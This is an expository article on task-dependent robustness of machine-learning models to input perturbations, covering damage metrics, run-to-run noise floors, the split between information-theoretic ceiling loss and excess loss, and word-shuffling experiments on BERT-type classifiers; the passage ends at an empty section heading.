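# Task dependence of robustness: why the same input perturbation hurts some tasks and not others

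## What it means for a task to be robust to a perturbation

In machine learning, a model is robust to a perturbation when that change to its input does not make its answers worse. Researchers test this by editing examples from an existing test (adding typos, reordering words, blurring a picture) and comparing the model's results before and after. The harm depends on the edit, the model, and the task, meaning what the model is asked about the input.

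We can ask three questions about the sentence "Anna Novak thought the concert in Leeds was wonderful": which person it names, whether the opinion is favourable, and whether the grammar is acceptable. The right answers are Anna Novak, yes and yes. We can also edit the sentence in three ways: put it in lower case, shuffle the words ("concert wonderful the Leeds Anna Novak was in thought"), or negate it ("Anna Novak did not think the concert in Leeds was wonderful").

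| Edit | Who is named? | Is the opinion favourable? | Is the grammar acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-casing | same answer | same answer | same answer |
| Word shuffling | same answer | same answer | changes to no |
| Negation | same answer | changes to no | same answer |

Only two of the nine answers ought to change, but a model may not behave that way. Removing the capitals hardly affects a reader, but a model that has learned to spot names by their capitals loses its cue. It may then fail on the first question and still do well on the second.

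A perturbation is a controlled change that a tester makes to an input before the model receives it. A task is a kind of question asked about an input, together with the rule that decides which answers are right. A perturbation is label-preserving if the right answer (the "label") stays the same, and label-changing if the right answer changes, in which case a good model must change its output. Whether a perturbation is label-preserving depends on the task, and sometimes also on the item.

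*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds this distinction into CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. Its invariance tests apply a label-preserving edit and check that the prediction stays the same. Its directional expectation tests apply an edit that should change the prediction in a stated way. A tester needs both because the same kind of edit, such as swapping one place name for another, can preserve the label in one task and change it in another. Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline doesn't change the tweet's sentiment. But if two duplicate questions ask about the population of England and one is edited to ask about Turkey, they are no longer duplicates, and a model that detects duplicate questions should change its prediction.

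Testers often assume that an edit preserves the label without checking. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites work in which a significant portion of supposedly label-preserving edits either changed the right answer or left human raters in disagreement about it. It is safer to have people relabel the edited items, as Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues did in *FLUKE* (2025), a set of language edits for six tasks. Negation changed the right answer in 53% of their sentiment items, 49% of their pronoun-resolution items and 41% of their dialogue items, so a tester who assumed that negation always reverses the sentiment would have marked about half the sentiment items wrongly. Some edits left no right answer, and the team threw those items out. For example, one arithmetic problem asked how many blue birds sat in some trees, and the edit turned a few of them into "sprat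 birds", which may or may not be blue.

Perturbations also differ in how the tester picks them. Average-case noise consists of edits chosen without using the model's output. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) used edits of this kind, changing characters and words to simulate slightly messy real text. An adversarial search uses the model's errors, or the gradients that show which change would increase them, to look for an edit that makes the model fail.

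### Four measures of damage

Write A for the score on clean inputs and A′ for the score on perturbed inputs, judged against whatever answers are right after the edit. With N items in the test, the four common measures are:

- accuracy drop = A − A′, in points
- relative drop = (A − A′) / A
- flip rate = (items that go from right to wrong + items that go from wrong to right) / N
- output consistency = (items with equivalent answers under every version of the input) / N

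Suppose a test has 100 items and the model gets 80 right. After the edit, it gets 6 of those 80 wrong and 4 of the other 20 right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, a drop of 2 points. The relative drop is 2/80, or 2.5%. The flip rate is 10%, because 6 + 4 = 10 of the 100 items switched between right and wrong.

Calculating output consistency also requires knowing whether the wrong answers match. Assuming each item has a single right answer, the two outputs agree on the 74 items that are right both times and disagree on the 10 flipped items. They may agree or disagree on the 16 items that are wrong both times, so consistency could be anywhere from 74% to 90%.

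The accuracy drop subtracts repairs from breakages (6 − 4), while the flip rate adds them (6 + 4), so repairs hide damage in the accuracy drop but not in the flip rate. In a small demonstration on science questions, *perturber* (2026), a software library for rewording test items, reports that swapping in easily confused words leaves accuracy almost unchanged on every model but changes around fifty answers on each. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) also reports changes in both directions after everyday edits such as typing errors, changed capitals and paraphrases. For Llama 3 70B on a set of factual questions, the average signed change was −0.04 and the average absolute change was 0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1.

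The same team has two complaints about the relative drop. First, it is asymmetric, because a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while the reverse counts as a gain of 700%. Second, it is undefined when the clean score is zero, so an average computed item by item leaves out every item the model first got wrong and then sometimes got right. They replace it with an old statistic, Cohen's h, defined as 2·arcsin(√A′) − 2·arcsin(√A). It gives a rise and the matching fall the same size, and it is defined for every pair of scores.

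Flip rates also need care because papers define "flip" differently, so the same model could have several published flip rates on the same test. The definition above comes from Otmakhova and colleagues, who call it unrobustness and write it as U = (100/N) · Σ|mᵢ − oᵢ|, where oᵢ and mᵢ record whether the model is right on item i before and after the edit. They deliberately count repairs as failures, arguing that a model that succeeds only after a rewording was relying on the wording. (When items earn partial credit, as in their name-finding task, U is the average size of the change in score rather than a share of items.) *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only changes from right to wrong, which would give 6 in the worked example. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) counts every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another, which would give between 10 and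 26.

Output consistency is attractive because it can be measured without an answer key. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) compute it over 24 versions of each item, including paraphrases, stray characters and changed settings, and a single differing answer is enough to fail an item. A model that was right 80% of the time, independently on each version, would be right on all 24 versions of an item only about 0.5% of the time. A consistency figure over 24 versions therefore doesn't show what the figure over two would be. The measure is also unsuitable for edits that change the correct label, because a sentiment model that gave the same answer after every negation would be failing.

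### How the measures can disagree about which task is fragile

Here are invented counts for three tasks of 100 items each, all under the same edit. Task A is the example above.

| Task | Right before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy drop | Relative drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 6 | 4 | 2 points | 2.5% | 10% |
| B | 80 | 3 | 0 | 3 points | 3.75% | 3% |
| C | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 point | 5% | 1% |

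Task B is the most fragile by accuracy drop, C by relative drop, and A by flip rate. The rankings differ because the relative drop magnifies losses on tasks where the model scored low to begin with, and the flip rate includes changes on individual items that cancel out in the average. The accuracy drop is probably the most important measure for someone who needs a certain number of right answers from a system, while the flip rate is more useful for checking whether the model's handling of an item depends on its wording.

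The size of a drop in accuracy also depends on how many answers are possible. On a balanced yes-or-no question, a model that an edit has reduced to guessing is still right half the time, so its accuracy can fall from 80% on clean inputs to about 50%, and lower only if it does worse than chance. On a task with thousands of possible answers, a model reduced to guessing could fall from 80% to nearly zero. A small drop on the grammar question and a large one on the naming question might therefore reflect the same degree of disruption to the model.

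### The noise floor

Language models often give different answers to an identical input, so some items will flip when the tester runs the unchanged test twice. The share of items that flip this way is the noise floor. A flip rate of 10% after an edit may therefore not be evidence that the edit had any effect.

If a model gets an item right with probability q on any one run, the probability that it gets the item right on one of two independent runs and wrong on the other is 2q(1 − q). An item that the model gets right nine times in ten will therefore flip in 18% of such pairs, even with no edit to the input. The noise floor of a test is the average of 2q(1 − q) over its items. It is zero when q is 0 or 1 for every item, and highest when q is close to 0.5 for many items.

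Setting the temperature to 0 is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words, but it does not reliably make repeated runs agree. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times at that setting on eight tasks and saw accuracy vary by up to 15% between runs. They suspect the cause is the shortcuts that providers use to serve many users at once, since a small model on their own machines, without those shortcuts, gave the same output every time. The problem persisted in *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build web software, where two runs of the same coding model at temperature 0 disagreed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), and two runs of a second model disagreed on 12.7%. With that much disagreement between repeated runs, the 10% in the worked example would be no evidence of harm.

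Average scores vary much less across repeated runs than results on single items do. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, found that mean scores barely moved over five repeats, although 49 of 280 pass-or-fail results changed at least once. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), where GPT-5.1 answered questions with the help of a scientific simulator, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 4.1 points over four runs, but 118 of 200 items (59%) changed between right and wrong. The noise floor for comparing two runs is lower than 59%, because four runs give an item more chances to change, but it is still very high. The 59% figure implies that an average pair of runs disagreed on between 30% and 39% of items.

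Comparing tasks is difficult because the floor, the rate at which answers change between runs on the same input, differs by task. Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of items about whether a path leads back to its start, but on only 50% of college mathematics items. If an edit had no effect on either task, mathematics would still show far more flipped answers.

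The obvious remedy is to run the clean test twice and subtract the flip rate between those runs from the flip rate after the edit. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separates run-to-run noise from the uncertainty from having a limited set of problems, and finds that two or three runs are enough to estimate both, at least on the one coding benchmark he examined. But subtraction is only approximate. If an edit moves an item's chance of success from q to r, the expected difference between the two flip rates is (r − q)(1 − 2q), which is negative when the edit makes an already likely success more likely. An edit can therefore change the model's behaviour and produce fewer flips than a rerun. Many studies skip the rerun. Otmakhova and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 at temperature 1 and report no such baseline, so an unknown share of those two models' flips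 is due to chance.

A second, stricter baseline is a harmless rewording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing an edit with a rerun shows whether the edit has any effect, but a paraphrase is needed to tell whether that effect is specific to the edit or would follow from almost any change to the text.

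### The question

Let D be the damage that an edit p does to a task t, on whichever measure one has chosen. It splits into four parts:

D(t, p) = average damage + (how fragile task t is in general) + (how harmful edit p is in general) + g(t, p)

The last term, g, is the task-by-perturbation interaction, the part of the damage that neither the task alone nor the edit alone explains. If g were zero everywhere, some tasks would still lose more points than others, but switching from lower-casing to shuffling would lower every task's score by the same number of additional points. Otmakhova and colleagues report that capitalisation edits change results by 11.5% in name-finding and 2.5% in sentiment. That difference alone is weak evidence of an interaction, because name-finding might be more fragile under every edit.

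The size of g also depends on the measure. Suppose two edits lower the score by 4 and 8 points on a task with a clean score of 80, and by 2 and 4 points on a task with a clean score of 40. Measured in points, there is an interaction, because the second edit lowers the score by 4 points more than the first on one task and by only 2 points more on the other. Measured as relative drops, there is no interaction, because the drops are 5% and 10% on both tasks. Dividing by the clean scores cannot remove a reversal, however. If lower-casing hurts name-finding more than shuffling does, and shuffling hurts the grammar task more than lower-casing does, the same is true of the relative drops.

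The dispute is then over whether there is an interaction beyond the noise floor and beyond changes in the right answer, how large it is, and what causes it. One explanation is that different edits destroy different information, and that tasks, or the models trained on them, differ in the information they need. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue instead that robustness mostly follows from how well a model has mastered a task, and that different label-preserving edits act as interchangeable noise. If they are right, g should be close to zero after adjusting for the clean score.

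## Theory: lost information and misplaced reliance

An edit can lower a model's score because it removed something that nobody could do the task without, or because it removed something that this particular model was relying on. To separate the two, call the best score that any model could reach on a given kind of input the ceiling. The accuracy drop then has two parts:

accuracy drop = ceiling loss + excess loss

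The ceiling loss is the ceiling on clean inputs minus the ceiling on perturbed inputs. The excess loss is the rest of the drop, which equals the increase in the model's shortfall below the ceiling. Suppose the best possible method recognises the animal in 98% of sharp photographs and 90% of blurred ones, while a model scores 95% and 70%. Of the model's 25-point drop, 8 points are ceiling loss, which only a sharper photograph could recover. The other 17 are excess loss, which a better model could avoid, and they match the increase in the shortfall from 3 points to 20.

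### A two-bit example

Suppose an input consists of two independent coin flips, recorded as bits A and B, and the perturbation replaces B with a fresh coin flip. The correct answers are still those for the original input, just as a blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. Task 1 is to report A, and its accuracy ceiling stays at 100%. Task 2 is to report B, and its ceiling falls from 100% to 50% because the perturbed input holds no information about the original B.

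A second perturbation that replaces A instead would lower the task 1 score by 50 points and leave the task 2 score unchanged. Across the two perturbations, each task loses 25 points on average, and each perturbation lowers scores by 25 points on average, so neither task is more fragile overall and neither perturbation is more harmful overall. All of the variation comes from the interaction term g, which is +25 or −25 in every cell. This happens even with perfect models, so it cannot be caused by a difference in how well the models have mastered the two tasks.

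Most real inputs contain the same fact more than once. Suppose the input also contains a copy of B that is wrong with probability 0.2, and the perturbation does not change this copy. The ceiling on task 2 then falls only to 80%. With three such copies with independent errors, the best method is a majority vote. It is right when at least two copies are right, which happens with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. Five copies would raise the ceiling to 94.2%.

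A model reaches these ceilings only if it uses the copies. Using them doesn't improve accuracy on clean inputs, where B is always right, but a model that keeps reading B after the perturbation scores 50%. The model may be unable to detect that B is now random. If half of all inputs were perturbed and the model could not detect which, reading the single copy would score 80% on both kinds of input, while reading B would average 75% (100% on clean inputs and 50% on perturbed ones). Reading the copy would, however, lower accuracy on clean inputs by 20 points. Some excess loss therefore results from tuning the model to clean inputs, and I would not call all of it a defect.

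A model can also rely on the wrong feature from the start. Suppose there are no copies, and B matches A in 90% of cases in both the training data and the clean test. A model trained on task 1 may learn to use B. It then scores 90% on clean inputs and 50% once B is random. The whole 40-point drop is excess loss, because A is intact and the ceiling is still 100%. A different model that uses A but makes random mistakes on 10% of the items also scores 90% on clean inputs, and it still scores 90% when B is random.

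| Task, and what the model reads | Ceiling, clean → perturbed | Model, clean → perturbed | Ceiling loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, reads A | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2, reads B | 100 → 50 | 100 → 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Task 2 with one noisy copy, reads B | 100 → 80 | 100 → 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Task 2 with three noisy copies, reads B | 100 → 89.6 | 100 → 50 | 10.4 | 39.6 |
| Task 1 with B matching A 90% of the time, reads B | 100 → 100 | 90 → 50 | 0 | 40 |
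| Task 2 with B matching A 90% of the time, reads A | 100 → 90 | 90 → 90 | 10 | −10 |

Three rows have the same accuracy drop of 50 points, but the avoidable share of that drop ranges from none to four-fifths. The last row has a negative excess loss because the model never used B and so was already missing those 10 points of accuracy before the perturbation. A model can look robust because it ignores a feature it should use.

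Two models with the same clean score on task 1 can differ by 40 points under the same edit, so the clean score alone does not determine the damage. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' claim that robustness mostly follows from mastery of the task therefore holds only if models with high scores have usually learned to read the right features, which is an empirical question. Even then, mastery could only reduce the excess loss.

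### What the damage depends on

Four factors follow from the example:

- Whether the right answer depends on the feature that the edit disturbs. If it doesn't, the ceiling stays where it was.
- How redundantly the input carries that feature. Each further copy that escapes the edit raises the ceiling on perturbed inputs.
- What the model learned to use. This decides how far the model falls below the ceiling, and it can make an edit harmful even when the answer doesn't depend on the disturbed feature at all.
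- How strictly the tester scores the output. If a task asks for A and B together and B is random, a tester who demands both gives a perfect reader of A 50%, while a tester who gives half credit for each bit gives it 75%. The gap widens with longer outputs. A model that gets each of ten independent fields right 95% of the time gets all ten right only 60% of the time.

In real text, the damage from one kind of edit depends on the task. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, deleted single words and measured how much this lowered the probability that BERT, an older language model, gave to the right label. In a hate-speech test, the words whose deletion lowered it most were mostly slurs. In a test of grammatical acceptability, the words with the largest effect in ungrammatical sentences included "is", "was" and "of". Deleting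 each of these lowered the log probability by about 2.3 bits or more on average, which corresponds to the probability falling to a fifth or less of its original value. They did not retrain the model or relabel the sentences, so these figures mostly reflect what the model relied on, and some deletions may have changed whether the sentence was grammatical.

### What noise can do to the ceiling

Adding noise to an input cannot improve the best achievable performance on a task. This is the data-processing inequality, an old result for which van Rooyen (2026) gives a short proof in *Beyond Blackwell*. Anyone who has the clean input could add the noise and then apply the best rule for noisy inputs, so the best rule for clean inputs must do at least as well. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves a version for any way of scoring errors, provided the perturbed input gives no information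 about the right answer beyond what the clean input gives. A tester can break this condition by accident, for example by using a tool that inserts typos only into favourable reviews, so that the typos reveal the answer. The result also assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the right answer.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the inequality does not rank edits by how much they hurt. A quantity called deficiency goes further by measuring how closely someone with only the perturbed input could imitate the clean one. Van Rooyen states the standard bound that follows from it, which is that the best attainable loss rises by at most the deficiency times the largest possible loss. One number therefore caps the ceiling loss on every task. But in the two-bit example, the cap has to be high enough for task 2, which loses 50 points, even though task 1 loses nothing. A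 high cap is therefore little help in predicting the loss on any particular task, though a low one would rule out a large loss on every task.

In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) identify when information can be removed from an input without lowering the best achievable performance. They group equivalent inputs into classes, such as all the orderings of the same words, and consider every task for which equivalent inputs have the same probabilities of each answer. They prove that knowing only an input's class is enough to do all of these tasks as well as the full input allows. For example, if a task depends on 1,000 coin flips but not on their order, the number of heads is enough, and storing it takes about 6 bits on average instead of 1,000. So replacing an input with an equivalent one doesn't lower the best achievable performance on any of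 these tasks, and neither does shuffling words when the probabilities of each answer depend only on word counts. Experiments with bag-of-words inputs address how many language tasks come close to meeting that condition.

The theorem requires the invariance to be exact. Its main form also assumes that the classes are countable and that scoring uses the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, so a trained model may still do badly on equivalent inputs.

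The argument so far assumes that the best predictor has unlimited computation, which matters if the edit scrambles information without destroying it. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of encrypting a review. The encrypted text contains as much information about the sentiment as the original, so the ceiling for an unlimited predictor is unchanged, but an ordinary model could only guess. They therefore measure "usable" information, meaning what a chosen family of models can extract. The data-processing inequality fails for a limited family, because processing such as decryption can make the task easier. Van Rooyen extends the inequality to some restricted sets of rules, such as those that satisfy a fairness requirement, but leaves computational limits to future work. In practice, a ceiling always applies to a particular class of models, which should be specified.

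### Robustness defined relative to a task

Many definitions of robustness require a model to give the same answer to every input within a set distance of the original, whatever the task. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, object that a change within that distance can alter the right answer. Software that represents words as points in space often puts "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences, but swapping them reverses the meaning of a review.

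Their alternative starts from an oracle, an idealised judge that always answers correctly and rejects any text to which the task doesn't apply. An oracle for film reviews would reject a recipe for risotto. A linguistic rule takes a text and a task, and may produce only texts that the oracle accepts. A model is then semantically robust to that rule if

average p′ ≥ p − τ

where p is its performance on the task, p′ is its performance on the texts that the rule produces, and τ is a small tolerance. Performance runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. The definition covers label-changing edits too, since a model must get the negated review right under its new label. It also makes the set of permitted edits depend on the task. Shuffling the words is a legitimate rule for the grammar question, but for the opinion question only if an opinion survives.

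La Malfa and Kwiatkowska prove how their definition relates to the distance-based ones, but they prove nothing about which tasks are fragile. The oracle is also an idealisation, and people have to stand in for it. Still, the definition captures failures that don't show up in accuracy on standard test data. In their experiments, models with about 90% accuracy on standard film-review sentences scored near or below chance on sentences that tested negation.

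*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) shows what can go wrong when training enforces robustness under a distance measure that doesn't fit the task. The model can be over-sensitive, changing its answer when the right answer hasn't changed, or over-invariant, keeping its answer when the right answer has changed. For example, suppose the smallest change that turns an image of a handwritten 3 into another digit has size r, and another image of a 3 lies further away than r. If training makes the model's answer constant only up to distance r, the model may still misclassify the distant 3. If training makes the answer constant beyond r, the model must misclassify the changed digit as a 3.

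The argument assumes that the distance is misaligned with the task. An aligned distance would put every image closer to all images with the same right answer than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because a program with access to it could label any new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled image. The two-bit example also shows that one distance cannot be aligned with two different tasks. Task 1 requires (0, 1) to be closer to (0, 0) than (1, 0) is, and task 2 requires the reverse.

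They also tested the problem on real networks, one of which had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the team edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn them into other digits, and human raters relabelled them. The network agreed with the raters on 12% of these images. The guarantee was correct, but it covered the original labels, many of which no longer matched the edited images. This was a deliberate search for bad cases on very simple images, so the 12% does not predict the effect of typing errors or camera noise.

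Tramèr and colleagues explain why such a network would do well on the ordinary test, using a mathematical model that resembles the case where B matched A. One feature determines the right answer, but a moderate change can reverse it. A second feature is nearly irrelevant in general but happens to match the answer in a tidied-up dataset, and only a large change can reverse it. They prove that a model using only the second feature scores well on that dataset, even under large perturbations, but misses changes that alter the right answer. Misplaced reliance therefore makes this model look robust, whereas it made the model in the two-bit example fragile.

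### Invariances that help one task and harm another

The same problem arises when people train a model before they know its task. In contrastive learning, a network receives two altered versions ("views") of each image, perhaps cropped or recoloured. It learns to give the two views similar internal codes and different images different codes. Whatever the views don't share tends to be missing from the code, so the choice of alterations determines what the network will be insensitive to.

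In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) prove that the best views for a known task share as little information as possible while each keeps everything relevant to the right answer. The best views depend on the task because the relevant information does. The proof assumes that the network keeps everything the views share and discards everything else.

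To test this, they made short videos of a digit moving across a background picture and controlled which features the two views shared. They then froze the network and, for each of three tasks, trained a simple classifier or locator on its codes.

| What the views share | Error in naming the digit | Error in classifying the background | Error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
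| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives an error of 90%, so sharing only the background left the network with almost no information about the digit. The table also suggests that the proof's assumption fails in practice. When the views shared all three features, the network kept the background and lost the digit. When they shared only position, digit classification was still far more accurate than guessing, so the network had kept information that it should have discarded under the assumption. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) also treats the task dependence of good views as a result that holds under this assumption, and proposes training networks to keep more of the input than the views share.

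Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) offer experimental evidence but no theorem in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. When they added rotation to the alterations used in training, accuracy at identifying which of four ways an image was turned fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, while accuracy at naming the object among 100 classes fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%. The training had removed much of the information needed for the rotation task but little of what the object task required. When they gave the network separate codes, each sensitive to one kind of alteration and insensitive to the rest, accuracy was 65.2% on the rotation task and 80.2% on the object task.

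*Feature Dropout* (2022) notes that popular alterations such as shifting the hue can erase what identifies a bird species. It argues that invariance therefore cannot fully explain why such alterations help. This makes me doubt that training on an alteration always makes a network insensitive to it, though Xiao and colleagues' rotation result suggests that it often does.

### Estimating the ceiling

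Researchers usually cannot calculate the ceiling for a real task. According to *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, even the best attainable performance on clean data generally cannot be calculated, so the paper gives upper and lower bounds. Testers instead estimate the ceiling by giving the perturbed inputs to people, or by training a new model on them.

Human raters are a good choice for judging whether information survived an edit when the edit resembles something people cope with every day, such as a misspelling, but not when a machine could undo an edit that they can't, as with encrypted text whose key is known. Raters may also disagree. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as relabelled only if at least 70% of their raters agreed on the new label, and the raters reached no consensus on 18 of 100 images from one kind of edit. Such an image may have lost its information or may no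 longer have a right answer, and the tester can't tell which from the disagreement alone. The test can also be circular. If the raters' majority answer defines the right answer after the edit, the majority scores 100% by construction, so the tester learns the new labels but not how much information about the old ones survived.

With retraining, the tester also applies the edit to the training data, trains a new model on it and scores that model on perturbed test items. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence follows, BERT extracted an average of 1.188 bits about the label from the original text and 1.130 bits from shuffled text, about 5% less. A model that had never seen shuffled text might have lost much more, and the difference between the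 two losses would have been excess loss.

But the same experiment shows a weakness of retraining. BERT still extracted 0.573 bits when it saw only the second sentence, which should not be enough to tell whether that sentence follows from the first. The people who wrote the second sentences had left patterns in them that hinted at the answer, and the model learned those patterns. Retraining therefore estimates the ceiling for a dataset, including its quirks, and that may be well above the ceiling for the intended task. A retrained model could also learn to exploit traces left by the editing tool.

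Retraining can also underestimate the ceiling if the training set is too small, the model overfits or the architecture is unsuitable. In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, overtraining sharply lowered the estimate of usable information but barely changed accuracy. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska found that extra training examples of a linguistic phenomenon helped some architectures handle it but did not help others. Someone who tested only the architectures that didn't improve might have concluded that the information wasn't there.

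Any score a person or a model achieves on the perturbed inputs is a lower bound on the ceiling, apart from sampling error and leaks of the kinds above, so a tester who has both scores can use the higher one. Suppose a model falls from 95% to 60%, while people score 85% on the perturbed inputs and a retrained model scores 90%. The ceiling loss is then at most 10 points, so at least 25 of the 35 points lost are excess loss. If people and the retrained model had also scored 60%, the tester would know much less, because a better method might still recover the answer.

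## Experiments that remove word order

Shuffling a sentence keeps all its words but destroys most of the information in the words' order. This is close to the two-bit example, where an edit removed one piece of information and left the other intact. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used BERT and related language models, which are small by current standards and had to be fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) separately for each task. The results are out of date as descriptions of AI systems, but the experiments are still the cleanest tests of whether an edit does the most harm to tasks that depend on the information it removes.

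### One shuffle, seven tasks

*Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each of seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. Six of the tasks have two possible answers. In the seventh, STS-B, a model rates how similar two sentences are. After fine-tuning, the team shuffled the words of one sentence in each item and left the rest unchanged. In QNLI, for example, they shuffled the question but not the passage that might answer it. They averaged the results over ten random shuffles.

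For the two-answer tasks, they kept only items that the classifier had answered correctly before the shuffle, and discarded some at random until both answers were equally common. Every task therefore started at 100%, and guessing would score 50%. They then calculated a word-order sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the accuracy of guessing, here 50. The score is 0 if shuffling changes no answers and 1 if accuracy falls to the level of guessing. For RTE it is (100 − 75.7) / 50 = 0.49. The table also shows a milder edit, in which the team swapped two nouns and left the other words in place.

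| Task | Question | Accuracy after shuffling | s | Accuracy after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 50.7% | 0.99 | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | 75.7% | 0.49 | 85.9% |
| QQP | Do the two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 0.34 | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 0.32 | 96.5% |
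| SST-2 | Is the film review favourable? | 84.0% | 0.32 | 97.8% |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 0.21 | 94.3% |

On STS-B, the correlation with human ratings (multiplied by 100) fell only from 89.67 to 87.80. Shuffling blocks of three words instead of single words lowered s to 0.30 on RTE and 0.09 on QNLI, but only to 0.87 on CoLA.

### Why the grammar task scored 0.99

Pham and colleagues marked the classifiers' answers on shuffled CoLA sentences against the original labels, so the task's extreme apparent fragility is misleading. Shuffling an acceptable sentence almost always makes it unacceptable, which changed the right answer for about half of the items. A perfect judge of grammar would reject nearly every shuffled sentence, score about 50% and receive an s close to 1.

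Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a classifier that correctly rejects shuffled sentences from one that is guessing. Let a be the share of acceptable sentences that the classifier still accepts after shuffling, and u the share of unacceptable sentences that it accepts after shuffling. Accuracy against the original answers is then (a + 1 − u) / 2, which is close to 50% whenever a and u are nearly equal. They could both be near zero, as when the classifier rejects almost everything, or both near a half, as when it guesses. In this case the classifiers rejected most of the shuffled sentences, and their average confidence rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95. Their fall to 50% was therefore largely correct behaviour, because the shuffling had changed labels.

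The right answer is also debatable in tasks with two texts. For example, people could disagree about whether two duplicate questions are still duplicates after one is scrambled. Pham and colleagues treat "no" as a way to reject nonsense, so they see the low scores as a fault. A company whose customers write garbled questions would want the classifier to work out what they meant, so it would see the same scores as robustness. A classifier that answered "no" to every shuffled pair would get s = 1 on RTE, QQP, MRPC and QNLI.

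Without CoLA, the scores range from 0.21 to 0.49. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that robustness follows from mastery could explain part of this variation. Of these tasks, RoBERTa was most sensitive to shuffling on RTE, where its ordinary accuracy was lowest (72.2%), and least sensitive on QNLI, where its accuracy was much higher (92.6%). Film reviews fit this view less well, because RoBERTa was most accurate on them (94.5%) but was hurt more by shuffling than on QNLI or QQP.

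The noun swaps are harder to reconcile with that view. Shuffling lowered scores by 16.0 points on film reviews and 10.6 on QNLI, while swapping two nouns lowered them by 2.2 points on film reviews and 5.7 on QNLI. The two edits rank the tasks in opposite orders, which suggests a task-by-perturbation interaction. The reversal is plausible because swapping two nouns seldom changes whether a review is favourable, but it can turn a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions into "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" Some of the predictions counted as errors on QNLI may be correct, since the passage may not answer the new question. However, the gaps between the tasks are only a few points, and the published table has no error bars.

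### What the classifiers used instead

Pham and colleagues investigated how classifiers could judge shuffled film reviews by deleting words and recording how the classifier's confidence changed, which gave an estimate of each word's influence. They looked at reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffles. These reviews were always favourable when the most influential word appeared in a dictionary of positive words, and unfavourable 94.4% of the time when it appeared in the list of negative words. They estimate that a single word is enough to predict the answer for at least 60% of the test examples.

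On QNLI, the classifier matched words between the question and the passage. RoBERTa, a BERT-type network, has 144 attention heads, which are components that link words to one another. The team identified 15 that linked similar words, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever they appeared. Switching off these 15 heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, about halfway to chance, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

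A further experiment shows that these shortcuts don't make the tasks themselves insensitive to word order. Before fine-tuning RoBERTa on a task, the team trained it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped. On shuffled text, the resulting classifiers had sensitivity scores 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as those of classifiers without this extra training. On QQP, s rose from 0.25 to 0.46, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed (91.12% to 91.19%). On RTE, s rose from 0.38 to 0.72 and accuracy rose by one point. As in the two-bit example, the same perturbation can affect two models very differently even when their clean scores are nearly the same.

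### Recovering the order from the words

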